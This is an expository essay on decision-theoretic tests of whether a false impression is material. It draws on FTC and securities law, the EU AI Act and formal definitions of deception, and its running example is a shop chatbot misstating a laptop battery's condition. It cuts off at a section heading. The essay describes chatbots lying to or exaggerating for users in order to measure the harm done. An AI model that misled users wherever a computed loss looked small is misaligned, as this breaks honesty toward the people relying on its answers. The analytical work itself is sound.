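# Decision-theoretic tests of materiality: when a false impression changes what a user would choose

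## The legal test and the decision model used to express it

In the law of deception, a statement is *material* if it is likely to affect what its listener decides. Many laws prohibit only material deception. A shop has probably broken such a law if it lies about a laptop's battery, but probably not if it lies about the year it opened. Regulators and courts developed this requirement for advertisers and company managers. It is now relevant to AI systems too, because people ask chatbots questions just before they buy something, sign something or take a medicine.

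Lawyers apply the requirement by judgment. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can turn much of that judgment into a calculation. The first step is to write down the user's *decision problem*, which consists of the actions open to the user, the facts that bear on them, and the value to the user of each action in each case. The next step is to check whether the false statement changes which action is best. The result is only as reliable as the inputs, several of which the legal tests don't specify.

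### The legal templates

The simplest template comes from American consumer law. In its policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1983), said it would find deception where a representation, omission or practice is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service. If consumers would probably have chosen differently without the deception, the claim is material and harm is likely, so the FTC called materiality and injury "different names for the same concept".

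Two footnotes in the letter are important for computing the test. One extends materiality beyond purchases. It cites a Commission complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which affect what people do with a car they already own. The other takes consumers' preferences as given. The Commission need not ask whether a preference for one product over another is objectively justified, and a real difference between products is immaterial if it is unlikely to affect what people choose.

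In practice, the FTC often presumes materiality instead of measuring it. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, and lets the company argue otherwise. Where no presumption applies, it may ask for evidence, such as a reliable consumer survey or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more. The FTC (2016) repeated its definition of materiality in a later enforcement policy statement.

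American securities law has a more elaborate version, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued, claiming that the companies' joint statement to voters left out facts about National's influence and how good the terms were. The court of appeals had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought that bar too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The Court also phrased this as a substantial likelihood that the shareholder would see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

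The mix matters because a fact is less important to someone who already knows most of what it implies. The statement to TSC's shareholders omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it disclosed that National held 34% of the shares and had nominated five of the ten directors. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to call the chairmanship obviously important given those disclosures.

The justices also declined to require proof that anyone's vote would have changed. They wrote that a court would ideally determine whether shareholders would have approved the deal on accurate information, but that nobody can answer this with certainty. They asked whether the fact would have carried real weight in the shareholder's deliberations. This test is easier to meet than one that requires a changed vote, since a shareholder can take a fact seriously and still vote the same way.

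The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) extended the standard to people who buy and sell shares. Basic had publicly denied merger negotiations three times during 1977 and 1978, while its officers were meeting and telephoning a prospective buyer. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. A merger under discussion may never happen, so the Court held that the materiality of such talks depends on the probability that the deal will go through, weighed against its magnitude for the company. Both quantities describe the merger, and its probability is easy to confuse with the probability that a shareholder would have acted differently.

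A low probability of harm does not rule out materiality either. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary of a later case, *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, the Court unanimously upheld a ruling about reports linking the cold remedy Zicam to loss of smell. Investors could find such reports significant even without a statistically significant correlation.

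The European Union's AI Act provides the only template that legislators wrote with AI in mind. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet three conditions. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must thereby cause them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". It must do so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else. The Act therefore requires significant harm in addition to a changed choice, whereas the FTC's approach counts a changed choice as likely injury.

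The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change that wording. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds to Article 5 only bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and provisions on how those bans apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows point (a) unchanged.

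### What the tests share and what they leave vague

All of these tests are counterfactual. They depend on whether a person who made a choice, or was about to make one, under a false impression would have chosen differently, or at least thought about the choice differently, without that impression. The AI Act states this condition most directly and *TSC* most cautiously.

The legal tests are much less definite about whose choice counts. They usually use a reasonable person in place of the actual listener. But when a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. It also treats a material practice as deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC's letter also cites the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, which counts a fact as material if the speaker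 knows that this particular recipient is likely to consider it important because of some peculiarity. This rule suits chatbots fairly well because a chatbot, unlike an advertiser, talks to one person at a time, who may have just explained in detail what they need.

The tests also set no numerical thresholds. Some require that a change of choice be "likely", and others require a "substantial likelihood" that a fact is important, but no court or agency discussed here gives a percentage. The FTC sets no minimum for how much worse off the consumer must be, and the AI Act does not quantify "significant harm".

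Some of this vagueness is deliberate. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt a bright line under which merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. It reasoned that any approach that always treats one fact as decisive will catch too much or too little, and it endorsed an advisory committee's warning against confining materiality to a rigid formula. Anyone proposing a computable test has to answer this objection. The best reply is probably that a decision model fixes only the arithmetic, while the facts, beliefs and values that go into it change with every case. This reply is weaker for the last part of the test, the cut-off, because someone has to pick a number and accept that it will misjudge some cases.

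### Why a developer would want such a filter

Almost any chatbot answer leaves some belief slightly off, because chatbots round numbers, simplify explanations and leave out nearly everything that is true about a subject. The obvious alternative to a materiality test, a rule against every false impression, is hard to fault as an ideal, but a developer who penalised all of these errors equally would train the system to overload its answers with qualifications. In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly worried that fear of liability for trifles might lead company managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which does not help anyone decide. An auditor with ten thousand flawed answers to review also needs to know which to read first.

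Whether a statement is false and whether it is material are separate questions. The court of appeals in *Basic* had held that even trivial merger talks become material once a company denies having them, because they make the denial untrue. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed: "It is not enough that a statement is false or incomplete" if the fact is otherwise insignificant. A literally true statement can also create a material false impression. For example, a shop might truthfully say that its technicians inspect every laptop, leading a buyer to believe, wrongly, that someone tested the battery and to buy a machine they would otherwise have passed over.

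A false statement can be unacceptable even if it is immaterial. A developer can forbid all false statements and use materiality only to decide how seriously to take each breach.

### The decision model

Suppose a user is thinking of buying a refurbished laptop from an online shop and asks the shop's chatbot about the battery. In a decision-theoretic model of this choice, the *states* are the ways the world might be (the battery is new or worn), and the *actions* are what the user can do (buy or not buy). Each combination of action and state has a *utility*, a number for how good that outcome is for the user, all things considered, including the price.

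| | Battery new | Battery worn |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +100 | −150 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 |

The fourth ingredient is the user's *belief*, the probability *p* the user assigns to the battery being new. The probability that it is worn is then 1 − *p*.

An action's *expected utility* is the average of its utilities across the states, with each state weighted by its probability. For buying, that comes to

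100*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 250*p* − 150.

Not buying has an expected utility of 0 whatever the user believes. So buying is the *best action*, the one with the highest expected utility, when 250*p* − 150 is greater than 0, which means when *p* is above 0.6. A user who is 70% confident in the battery expects to gain 25 by buying. At 50% confidence, the same user expects to lose 25 and should keep looking. The probability at which the best action changes, here 0.6, is the *switching point*.

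The switching point is above one half because a bad purchase hurts this user more than a good one helps. In general, if buying gains *G* in the good state and loses *L* in the bad one, and not buying is worth 0, the switching point is *L*/(*G* + *L*). A user who travels for work might put the worn battery at −400, which raises the switching point to 0.8. Someone who will keep the laptop plugged in might put it at −10, and then buying is best at any belief above about 0.09. The same false claim about the battery could easily decide the first user's purchase and make no difference to the second's. The model takes these values as given, much as the FTC does with consumers' preferences.

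The switching point depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, so the choice is the same whether the user's scale is in dollars or cents. The size of a loss does depend on the unit, so a rule that sets a minimum loss needs a fixed unit, unlike a rule that looks only at changed choices.

Expected utility gives the best action for a person with given beliefs and values. Using it to predict what a user will do assumes that people choose that action, but they don't always. For example, some buyers will want the laptop because it is blue.

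### From statement to cut-off

With these pieces in place, the test runs in five steps.

1. Statement. Work out what the chatbot said, implied or left out. "The battery is new" is the easy case. "We replace worn parts before sale" may suggest the same thing without asserting it.

2. Belief. Estimate two probabilities. One is the *informed belief*, which the user would hold after hearing, truthfully, what the chatbot knows. It need not be 0 or 1: if the shop's records show only that half of this batch got new batteries, the informed belief is 0.5. The other is the belief that the user actually holds after the conversation. If the chatbot's words or omissions have moved the user away from the informed belief, the user has a *false impression*.

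3. Choice. Find the best action under the false impression and again in a *comparison case*, which may be the truth told, nothing said, or no conversation at all. If the actions differ, there is a *choice change*. With the truth told as the comparison, this happens only when the two beliefs fall on opposite sides of the switching point. A push from 0.65 to 0.95 leaves the user buying either way, while a push from 0.55 to 0.65 turns a refusal into a purchase. On this point the model is stricter than *TSC*, because a reasonable buyer might well give weight to a fact that separates 0.95 from 0.65.

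4. Loss. Calculate the *decision loss*, the expected value that the user gives up because of the choice change. It is a close relative of the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing.

5. Cut-off. Compare the result with a *materiality cut-off*, the size of effect below which the rule treats a false impression as immaterial.

The legal tests differ in where they set a cut-off. The FTC's test sets it at the third step, based on how likely the user's choice is to change. For a single user whose beliefs and values are fully known, the model gives a yes or no at that step. Likelihood comes in when the speaker is unsure which user it is talking to. The AI Act adds a second cut-off at the fourth step, based on the size of the harm, and includes harm to other people. The laptop table covers only the buyer, so a developer modelling the European rule would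 have to add other people's losses separately.

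## How a false statement changes a belief, a choice and its value

A buyer who thinks the refurbished laptop's battery is equally likely to be new or worn should not buy the laptop, because a 0.5 probability that the battery is new is below the switching point of 0.6. The shop's chatbot then says the battery is new. Whether this changes the buyer's decision depends first on how much they trust the chatbot.

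### From statement to belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns trust into a number. The evidence here is only that the chatbot *said* the battery was new. So the buyer has to judge how often the chatbot would say this if the battery really were new (call that *h*) and how often it would say it if the battery were worn (*f*). If *p* is the buyer's prior, meaning the probability before the conversation, the belief afterwards is

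*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the buyer thinks the chatbot is 90% reliable, meaning it correctly describes nine in ten batteries of either kind. Then *h* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, so a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, and the buyer buys. Another buyer, who thinks this seller calls every battery new, sets both *h* and *f* to 1 and stays at 0.5, so the lie changes nothing for that buyer.

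Odds are often easier to work with. The statement multiplies the odds of a new battery by *h*/*f*, which is 9 for the trusting buyer. Someone who starts at 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, ends up at even odds and still shouldn't buy. But the switching point is odds of 3 to 2, so any source that the buyer thinks is more than 60% reliable will push someone who starts at 0.5 past it. A user who is close to a decision doesn't have to trust a chatbot very much for its errors to matter.

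### Lying, deceiving and damaging

The two buyers heard the same lie, but only one ended up with a false impression. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) gives definitions that distinguish such cases. They apply to a game in which a sender who knows the true state sends a message to a receiver, who then acts.

- A message is a *lie* if its accepted meaning rules out the state that the sender knows to be true. What the receiver makes of it is irrelevant.
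- A message is *deceptive* if some other message open to the sender would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth.
- A message is *damaging* if some other message would have led the receiver to a better action, given the true state.

With two states, "closer to the truth" means a higher probability on the true one. With more states, Sobel's main definition requires that the true state become no more probable relative to any other state, and less probable relative to at least one.

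Lies that the listener fully anticipates need not deceive or block the exchange of information. If every seller in a trade inflates by one grade, calling worn batteries "good" and new ones "excellent", buyers who know the custom learn exactly what honest grades would have taught them. Letters of recommendation may work somewhat like this. Sobel proves a general version for games in which the choice of message doesn't itself affect how well either side does. In any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which each side responds as well as it can to the other) where the receiver acts on what the sender says, the messages can be shuffled so that the sender uses each one to mean something else. Once the receiver adjusts, the same actions follow as before, but the sender is now lying.

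All of this depends on the receiver knowing the code. A first-time customer of the shop probably doesn't, and may be what Sobel calls *credulous*, taking each statement at its accepted meaning. A credulous buyer who hears a lie assigns zero probability to the truth. Sobel points out that the reasonable consumer in the FTC's policy could be credulous or good at discounting sales talk. Whether a claim deceives may depend on which of them the regulator has in mind.

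Deception doesn't require a naive listener either. Suppose a seller always says "new" about new batteries and also says it about half of the worn ones, and the buyer knows this. If the buyer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the battery is new, hearing "new" raises it to two thirds by Bayes' rule. That is above the switching point, so the buyer buys. If this particular battery is worn, the seller has lied to the buyer, deceived them and cost them 150, even though the buyer's beliefs were as good as anyone could form from the evidence. The buyer still gains from the conversation on average. Half the time the battery is new and the buyer gains 100, a quarter of the time it is worn and the lie costs 150, and the rest of the time the seller admits that it is worn and the buyer gets 0. The average gain is 12.5, compared with 0 for a buyer who ignores the seller. Sobel finds that in standard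 models, too, receivers can prefer a conversation in which they know they will sometimes be misled to one that tells them nothing.

Sobel defines deception without reference to consequences, whereas the FTC requires materiality before it will find deception. Sobel's concept of damage is closer to the FTC's concept of deception and, by Sobel's account, covers everything the agency requires. In Sobel's terms, a test of materiality identifies the deceptive messages that are also damaging.

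### Listeners who misread what they hear

So far, the buyers have either known how honest the seller is or taken its words literally. Real users often hold a mistaken belief about how reliable a chatbot is. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, analyses listeners with this kind of mistaken belief. They choose the action they believe is best, and an outside observer who knows the true probabilities calculates how well they do.

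One example is a British driver looking for the way into a German car park, where the right-hand gate is the entrance 80% of the time. The driver assumes it is usually the left-hand one, as at home, and so would get in without trouble only 20% of the time if there were no signs. The signs say *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit). If the driver reads German, the signs raise the success rate to 100%, a larger gain than for a driver who already knew the local custom. If the driver wrongly thinks *Ausfahrt* means entrance, the success rate falls to zero, so the signs leave this driver worse off even though they are accurate.

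Overreacting to a signal is more dangerous than underreacting to it. For two states and two possible signals, Braghieri proves that a signal is sure to do no harm, whatever the decision, only if the listener ignores it or moves in the right direction and no further than the evidence warrants. Suppose the chatbot has weak evidence that would justify moving from 0.5 to 0.55, but states it as plain fact. A cautious buyer who moves to 0.52 doesn't buy and loses nothing. A buyer who moves to 0.9 makes a purchase with an expected value of −12.5. If the evidence is instead strong enough to justify 0.9, a buyer who moves only to 0.55 misses a good laptop but is no worse off than without the chatbot.

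*Confidence and Organizations* (2026) expresses such overreaction with one parameter, the probability that the signal reveals the state exactly. Otherwise the signal is a random draw that carries no information. Someone who overestimates this probability gives the signal too much weight. In the weak-evidence case, the signal reveals the state only 10% of the time, which justifies raising a prior of 0.5 to 0.55. A buyer who raises it to 0.9 is treating the signal as if it revealed the state 80% of the time.

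Two mistakes can also cancel out. Roel and Staab (2021), in *The benefits of being misinformed*, find that a wrong prior and a tendency to misperceive evidence each make a person worse off, but that someone unaware of these errors can do better with both than with one. In the laptop example, a buyer might overtrust the chatbot as before, treating weak evidence as 90% reliable, but start with a prior of 0.1, which is too low. This buyer ends at 0.5 and rightly refuses. If someone first corrects the prior by truthfully saying that half of the shop's batteries are new, the same buyer ends at 0.9 and makes the bad purchase. So a developer can't assume that each true statement, taken alone, improves a user's choice.

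Braghieri uses "deception" only when the sender meant to make the receiver's beliefs less accurate, and calls honest failures "misunderstandings". The distinction matters for blame, but the arithmetic that follows doesn't depend on it. This is helpful because it is often unclear whether a chatbot intended anything.

### From belief to choice and loss

Write *a*(*q*) for the best action at belief *q*, and EU(*a* | *p*) for the expected utility of action *a* computed with probability *p*. Let *p* be the informed belief, *q* the false impression, and *r* the belief the user would hold in the comparison case. Then:

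- there is a choice change if *a*(*q*) ≠ *a*(*r*);
- the decision loss is EU(*a*(*r*) | *p*) − EU(*a*(*q*) | *p*).

In this section the comparison case is telling the truth, so *r* equals *p*. The decision loss then can't be negative, because *a*(*p*) is by definition the best action at *p*. (It can be negative with other comparison cases, as the next section explains.) Braghieri uses the same formula to measure what a biased listener loses.

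For the laptop, the decision loss is the absolute difference between 250*p* and 150 if *p* and *q* are on opposite sides of 0.6, and zero if they are on the same side.

| Informed belief | False impression | Choice change | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.61 | Yes, buys | 2.5 |
| 0.61 | 1.0 | No, buys anyway | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes, buys | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes, refuses | 75 |

The size of the change in belief is a poor guide to the buyer's loss, just as it is to their choice. A buyer moved from 0.59 to 0.61 loses almost nothing, because at 0.59 they were already close to indifferent. The false impression affects the loss only by which side of the switching point it puts the buyer on. A buyer whose informed belief is 0.5 loses 25 whether the chatbot raises their belief to 0.61 or to 0.99.

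The last row shows that false alarms also harm the buyer. When a chatbot wrongly criticizes a good battery, the buyer passes up a laptop worth 75 in expectation.

All of these losses are calculated from the informed belief, and calculating them from the facts can give a very different figure. The buyer whose belief moved from 0.5 to 0.9 loses 150 if the battery turns out to be worn, but gains 100 from the false impression if it turns out to be new. Given what the chatbot knew, the two outcomes were equally likely, so the expected loss is half of 150 minus half of 100, which is 25. Judging by the facts holds the chatbot responsible for luck. If the chatbot knew that the battery was worn, the informed belief was 0 and both methods give a loss of 150.

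Even a large false impression can leave a choice unchanged if it only shifts probability between states where the same action is best. Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, considers a receiver who accepts or rejects a proposal, gaining a fixed amount if the state is acceptable and losing a fixed amount if it isn't. The laptop table is an example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 150. Only the total probability of the acceptable states affects such a choice. If the battery could also be lightly used, and the buyer would be just as happy with that as with a new one, a chatbot that calls a lightly used battery new may create a thoroughly false belief without causing any decision loss. The same falsehood could matter to a buyer choosing *which* laptop to buy, or how many, and Sobel uses different measures of deception for those choices.

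The results also depend on which actions the model includes. Suppose the shop sells a right of return for 20. Buying with this protection is worth 80 if the battery is new and −20 if it is worn, so its expected value is 100*p* − 20. There are now two switching points. The buyer should refuse if *p* is below 0.2, buy with protection if it is between 0.2 and about 0.87, and buy without protection if it is higher.

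This reverses the first two rows of the table. Raising the buyer's belief from 0.59 to 0.61 no longer changes the choice, since the buyer takes the protection either way. Raising it from 0.61 to 1.0 leads the buyer to decline the protection, giving up an option worth 41 for one worth 2.5, a loss of 38.5. An analyst who forgot about the return policy would have judged the more harmful falsehood immaterial.

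### What the truth is worth

A user who hears the truth before choosing can avoid these losses. In a 1966 paper, the engineer Ronald Howard set out how to calculate the value of information. This value is the expected utility of learning something and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing straight away. *Perfect* information removes all doubt about the state. A buyer who has no return option but will learn the battery's true condition before choosing buys only if it is new, and so expects 100*p*.

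| Prior | Choosing now | Learning the truth first | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (refuse) | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0 (indifferent) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 25 (buy) | 70 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 75 (buy) | 90 | 15 |

The truth is worth most at the switching point, so a chatbot's accurate answer can help most when the user is torn between the two choices. Below that point, the buyer would refuse without further information, so the truth helps only if the battery is new. Its value is 100*p*, which rises with *p*. Above the switching point, the buyer would buy, so the truth helps only if the battery is worn, and its value is 150(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* rises.

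Imperfect information is worth less. If the source really is 90% reliable and the prior is 0.5, half the time the buyer hears "new", raises their probability to 0.9 and makes a purchase worth 75. The other half, they hear "worn" and refuse, so the source is worth 37.5 on average. A source that is only 55% reliable is worth nothing to this buyer, because neither answer would raise their probability above 0.6. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the general point that a signal can change a person's beliefs and still have no value for a particular decision.

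Can true information be worth less than nothing? The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that it can't, for an ideal chooser who gets it free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof is short. Pick whichever action is best now. After hearing any piece of evidence the user can still take that action, so the best action at that point is at least as good. Averaging over everything the user might hear, weighted by its probability, gives

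average of (best expected utility after the evidence) ≥ best expected utility now.

Free information has positive value exactly when it could change the user's choice, that is, when no single action stays best whatever the user learns.

A graph of the best action's expected utility against the buyer's belief shows the same thing. The line is flat at 0 up to a belief of 0.6 and then climbs. Economists call this the *value function*, and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, uses the fact that it is always convex, meaning that it only bends upwards. Evidence can move the buyer's belief to either side of the prior. Because the line only bends upwards, the average value across those possible beliefs can't be lower than the value at the prior.

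Whitmeyer also shows that giving people an extra option doesn't always make them value information more. In one example, a doctor who can either put a cast on an injured hand or do nothing gains the option of a cautious, middling treatment. Evidence that would have changed the doctor's choice between the first two options may now leave the doctor choosing the middle one. The laptop's right of return has a similar effect, cutting the value of perfect information from 50 to 20 at a prior of 0.5. But when a false statement pushes the buyer's belief to 0.9, the right of return raises the decision loss from 25 to 55, because the buyer now has a better option to be talked out of. The value of perfect information is therefore not a reliable measure of the loss a false statement causes.

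### Why trusted lies escape the guarantee

Good's result requires the user to learn something true, pay nothing for it and revise their beliefs correctly. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes some of these conditions by extending the result to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out a stricter condition: the user must be certain that they *will* revise their beliefs correctly. A person who doubts this can be rationally required to turn down free information.

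The theorem can still apply to lies, because a listener learns only what the speaker said. Neth illustrates this with a stranger at a racecourse who offers an opinion on which horse will win. Similarly, "The chatbot said that the battery is new" is true even when the battery is worn. An ideal listener with accurate views about how often the chatbot lies is therefore still protected, and can always give its words no weight. *The Value of Misinformation and Disinformation* (2019) notes that in games between a leader and followers, information has neither positive nor negative value if its recipients ignore it.

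The protection fails when the listener is wrong about the speaker. Suppose the chatbot calls every battery new, but the buyer thinks the chatbot is 90% reliable. The buyer calculates that consulting it is worth 37.5. In fact the buyer always hears "new", raises their probability that the battery is new to 0.9, and buys, for an average result of −25. Without the chatbot they would have refused and got 0, so consulting it is actually worth −25. They can't tell this from their own calculation.

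That figure equals the decision loss computed earlier, and Braghieri explains why. The value of a signal to a biased listener is its value to an ideal listener, plus the loss the listener's wrong prior would have caused without the signal, minus the average decision loss from misreading it. The chatbot's statement has no value to an ideal listener, because the chatbot says the same about every battery, and the buyer's prior was right, so only the decision loss is left. For a listener who starts out badly wrong, like the British driver, the loss from the wrong prior can be large enough that even a rather misleading source is better than none.

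### Probability of a switch or expected loss

A developer could apply the materiality cut-off to the probability that a false impression changes the user's choice, or to the decision loss it can be expected to cause. If the speaker doesn't know exactly which user it is talking to, the two have a simple relationship:

expected loss = probability of a choice change × average loss among those who change.

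The chance that a false statement changes a choice and the expected loss it causes can rank falsehoods in opposite orders. For example, one false statement might raise every laptop buyer's probability from 0.59 to 0.61, which changes every buyer's choice and causes an expected loss of 2.5. Another, about a medicine, might change the choice of only one user in a hundred but cause that user a loss of 5,000 on the same scale, for an expected loss of 50. An auditor deciding which flawed answers to read first should start with the medical one, but a test based only on changed choices would rank the laptop one first.

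The switch test also fails when the user is choosing an amount. In a standard example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a person picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the true value. Their best choice is the average value they expect, so any false impression that moves this average changes the choice, and a switch test would count it as material. The decision loss is the square of the shift in the average. A shift one-tenth as large causes one-hundredth of the loss, so a cut-off on loss can screen out small shifts.

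On the other hand, the expected loss requires much more information. The FTC, which stops at the changed choice, never has to put a number on how much each buyer wanted the product. A developer who measures losses has to estimate those numbers. Nor does measuring losses remove the sharp edge at the switching point. If the informed belief is close to 0.6, mistakes in estimating it hardly matter, because the loss there is small anyway. But if the informed belief is 0.5 and the false impression is close to 0.6, a slight misjudgment of the false impression makes the difference between a loss of 0 and a loss of 25. (How to proceed when the switching point itself is unknown is the subject of a later section.)

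Expected loss is similar to, but not the same as, the balance of probability and magnitude that the U.S. Supreme Court adopted in *Basic* for merger talks. In an invented example, a shareholder can sell today for $22. The shares will be worth $46 if a merger goes through and $20 if it doesn't, and the informed probability of a merger is 0.2. The merger would add $26, so probability times magnitude is $5.20, and keeping the shares is worth $25.20. If the company falsely denies the talks and the shareholder's belief drops to 0.02, keeping the shares seems to be worth only $20.52, so the shareholder sells. The decision loss is $3.20, which is less than $5.20 because the shareholder sold for $2 more than the shares would be worth without a merger.

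An unlikely merger can therefore be material under either calculation. But at a market price of $26, the shareholder should sell with or without the denial, so the decision loss is zero, while probability times magnitude is still $5.20. A court could still find the denial material, because *Basic* doesn't require that it change the shareholder's choice.

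## Regret: whether the user would have done better without the conversation

A buyer who believes a chatbot's lie may be no worse off than if they had never used the chatbot, because they might have made the same mistake anyway. They would have avoided it if the chatbot had told them the truth. So the size of the loss, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on the comparison case. Researchers who define deception mathematically have chosen different ones.

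### The no-conversation definition

The simplest comparison is between how the user did and how they would have done without the conversation. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai et al., 2024) uses this comparison to define deception as a kind of *regret*, meaning how much worse someone does than they would have done under some alternative. In the paper's example, Sam tells Luca about some features of a house Sam is selling, and Luca decides whether to sign up for a showing.

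Sam sees the true state of the house and sends Luca a message. Luca updates a prior belief using the message and a possibly mistaken mental model of how Sam chooses messages, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the new belief. The laptop buyer is in the same position, and their trust in the chatbot corresponds to Luca's model of Sam. The mathematical setting is a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who makes a series of choices without seeing everything that matters. Here that person is Sam, who sees Luca's actions but generally doesn't know Luca's beliefs.

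Luca's regret is then

(total reward from acting on the prior) − (total reward from acting on the beliefs Luca has after Sam's messages).

Both totals use the true state of the house and add up the rewards from every step of the interaction. Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive, neutral if it is zero, and "altruistic" if it is negative.

This is the order of subtraction that the paper's explanation requires, but the printed formula has it the other way round:

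Σₜ E[reward in state *s* when Luca acts on belief *b*ₜ] − Σₜ E[reward in state *s* when Luca acts on prior *b*₀].

Under the printed formula, a harmful message gets a negative score, which the paper's labels would classify as altruistic. Suppose a laptop buyer who starts at 0.5 hears that a worn battery is new, and buys. They get −150 instead of the 0 from refusing. The printed formula gives −150, while the order of subtraction in the explanation gives 150. The figures below follow the explanation, so a positive number is a loss to the user.

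This definition uses the earlier formula for decision loss, EU(*a*(*r*) | *p*) − EU(*a*(*q*) | *p*), with *r*, the belief in the comparison case, set to the user's prior. It scores actions by the facts instead of the informed belief *p*, but this gives the same result because Sam knows the facts.

For practical reasons, Abdulhai and colleagues measure how the listener fares. Speakers inevitably leave things out, and true statements can mislead. A false statement can also bring a badly informed listener closer to the truth, or lead them to an action that serves them better. This measure can handle all of these cases without requiring a judgment about whether each sentence is true or what the speaker should have said.

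One drawback of adding up rewards over the whole interaction is that help with one choice can offset harm in another. Suppose the shop's chatbot talks a buyer out of a useless accessory, saving them 200, and then lies about the battery, costing them 150. The total regret is −50, so the chatbot counts as altruistic.

### What each comparison lets through

Two buyers show how much the answer depends on the comparison case. Both have the original table of values, so their switching point is 0.6. Ana starts with a probability of 0.7 that the battery is new. The chatbot knows it is worn but tells her it is new. Ben starts at 0.5. The shop's records would justify 0.8, but the chatbot exaggerates and he ends up at 0.95.

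| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Informed belief | 0 | 0.8 |
| Belief after the chatbot's claim | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Result with no conversation | −150 (buys) | 0 (refuses) |
| Result if told the truth | 0 (refuses) | 50 (buys) |
| Result after the claim | −150 (buys) | 50 (buys) |
| Loss against no conversation | 0 | −50 |
| Loss against the truth | 150 | 0 |

Under the 2024 definition, the lie to Ana is neutral, because she would have bought the laptop without it. This is hard to accept, because the chatbot knew its answer was false and a truthful one would have saved her 150. If the baseline is no conversation, any lie that only confirms a mistake the user was already going to make counts as neutral. There could be many such lies, since people often ask questions to get reassurance about something they have more or less decided.

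The exaggeration to Ben passes under either comparison. It leaves him 50 better off in expectation than if he had never asked, so it would count as altruistic under the 2024 definition. He also does as well as he would have with the truth, because 0.8 is already enough to justify buying. But his false impression would leave him worse off if the shop also sold the right of return from the earlier example. He would then buy the laptop with that protection at both his prior of 0.5 and the informed 0.8, and his expected payoff, calculated from the informed belief, would be 60. At 0.95 he would decline the protection, and his expected payoff by the same belief would be only 50. The exaggeration would therefore leave him 10 worse off under both comparisons.

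The two losses have a simple relationship:

loss against the truth = loss against no conversation + what the truth would have gained the user.

For Ana this is 150 = 0 + 150, and for Ben, without the right of return, it is 0 = −50 + 50. The last term can't be negative because it is a loss measured against the truth, so any false impression that causes a loss against no conversation causes at least as large a loss against the truth. If users' priors are accurate on average, the average of the last term is the value of the chatbot's information, so the choice of comparison matters most when that information is useful.

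This ordering holds for losses but not for changed choices. The chatbot changed Ben's choice compared with no conversation, when he would have refused to buy, but not compared with knowing the truth, when he would still have bought. The word "otherwise" in the AI Act's condition about changed decisions could refer to either comparison. If it refers to the first, Ben's purchase would meet that condition but not the one about significant harm, since he expects to gain.

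The truth comparison has a difficulty of its own, which is that it also penalises silence. If the chatbot never mentions the battery, Ana buys the laptop and loses the same 150 that she loses after the lie. When she has asked about the battery and the shop knows the answer, that seems fair. But some of the many facts that any answer leaves out would have changed somebody's choice. Should a shop's chatbot have to volunteer that a competitor sells the same laptop for less? Someone has to decide which truths a chatbot owes its users before anyone can calculate the loss from not hearing them. Sobel's definition of a damaging message narrows this a little by comparing the message only with others that the sender could have sent. (Causal models, which come next, give the truth comparison a more exact form.)

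When a chatbot answers a direct question, the truth is probably the better comparison, because the question makes clear what the user wants to find out. The comparison with no conversation is still useful for judging whether a chatbot does its users more good than harm overall.

### Removing one statement or the whole conversation

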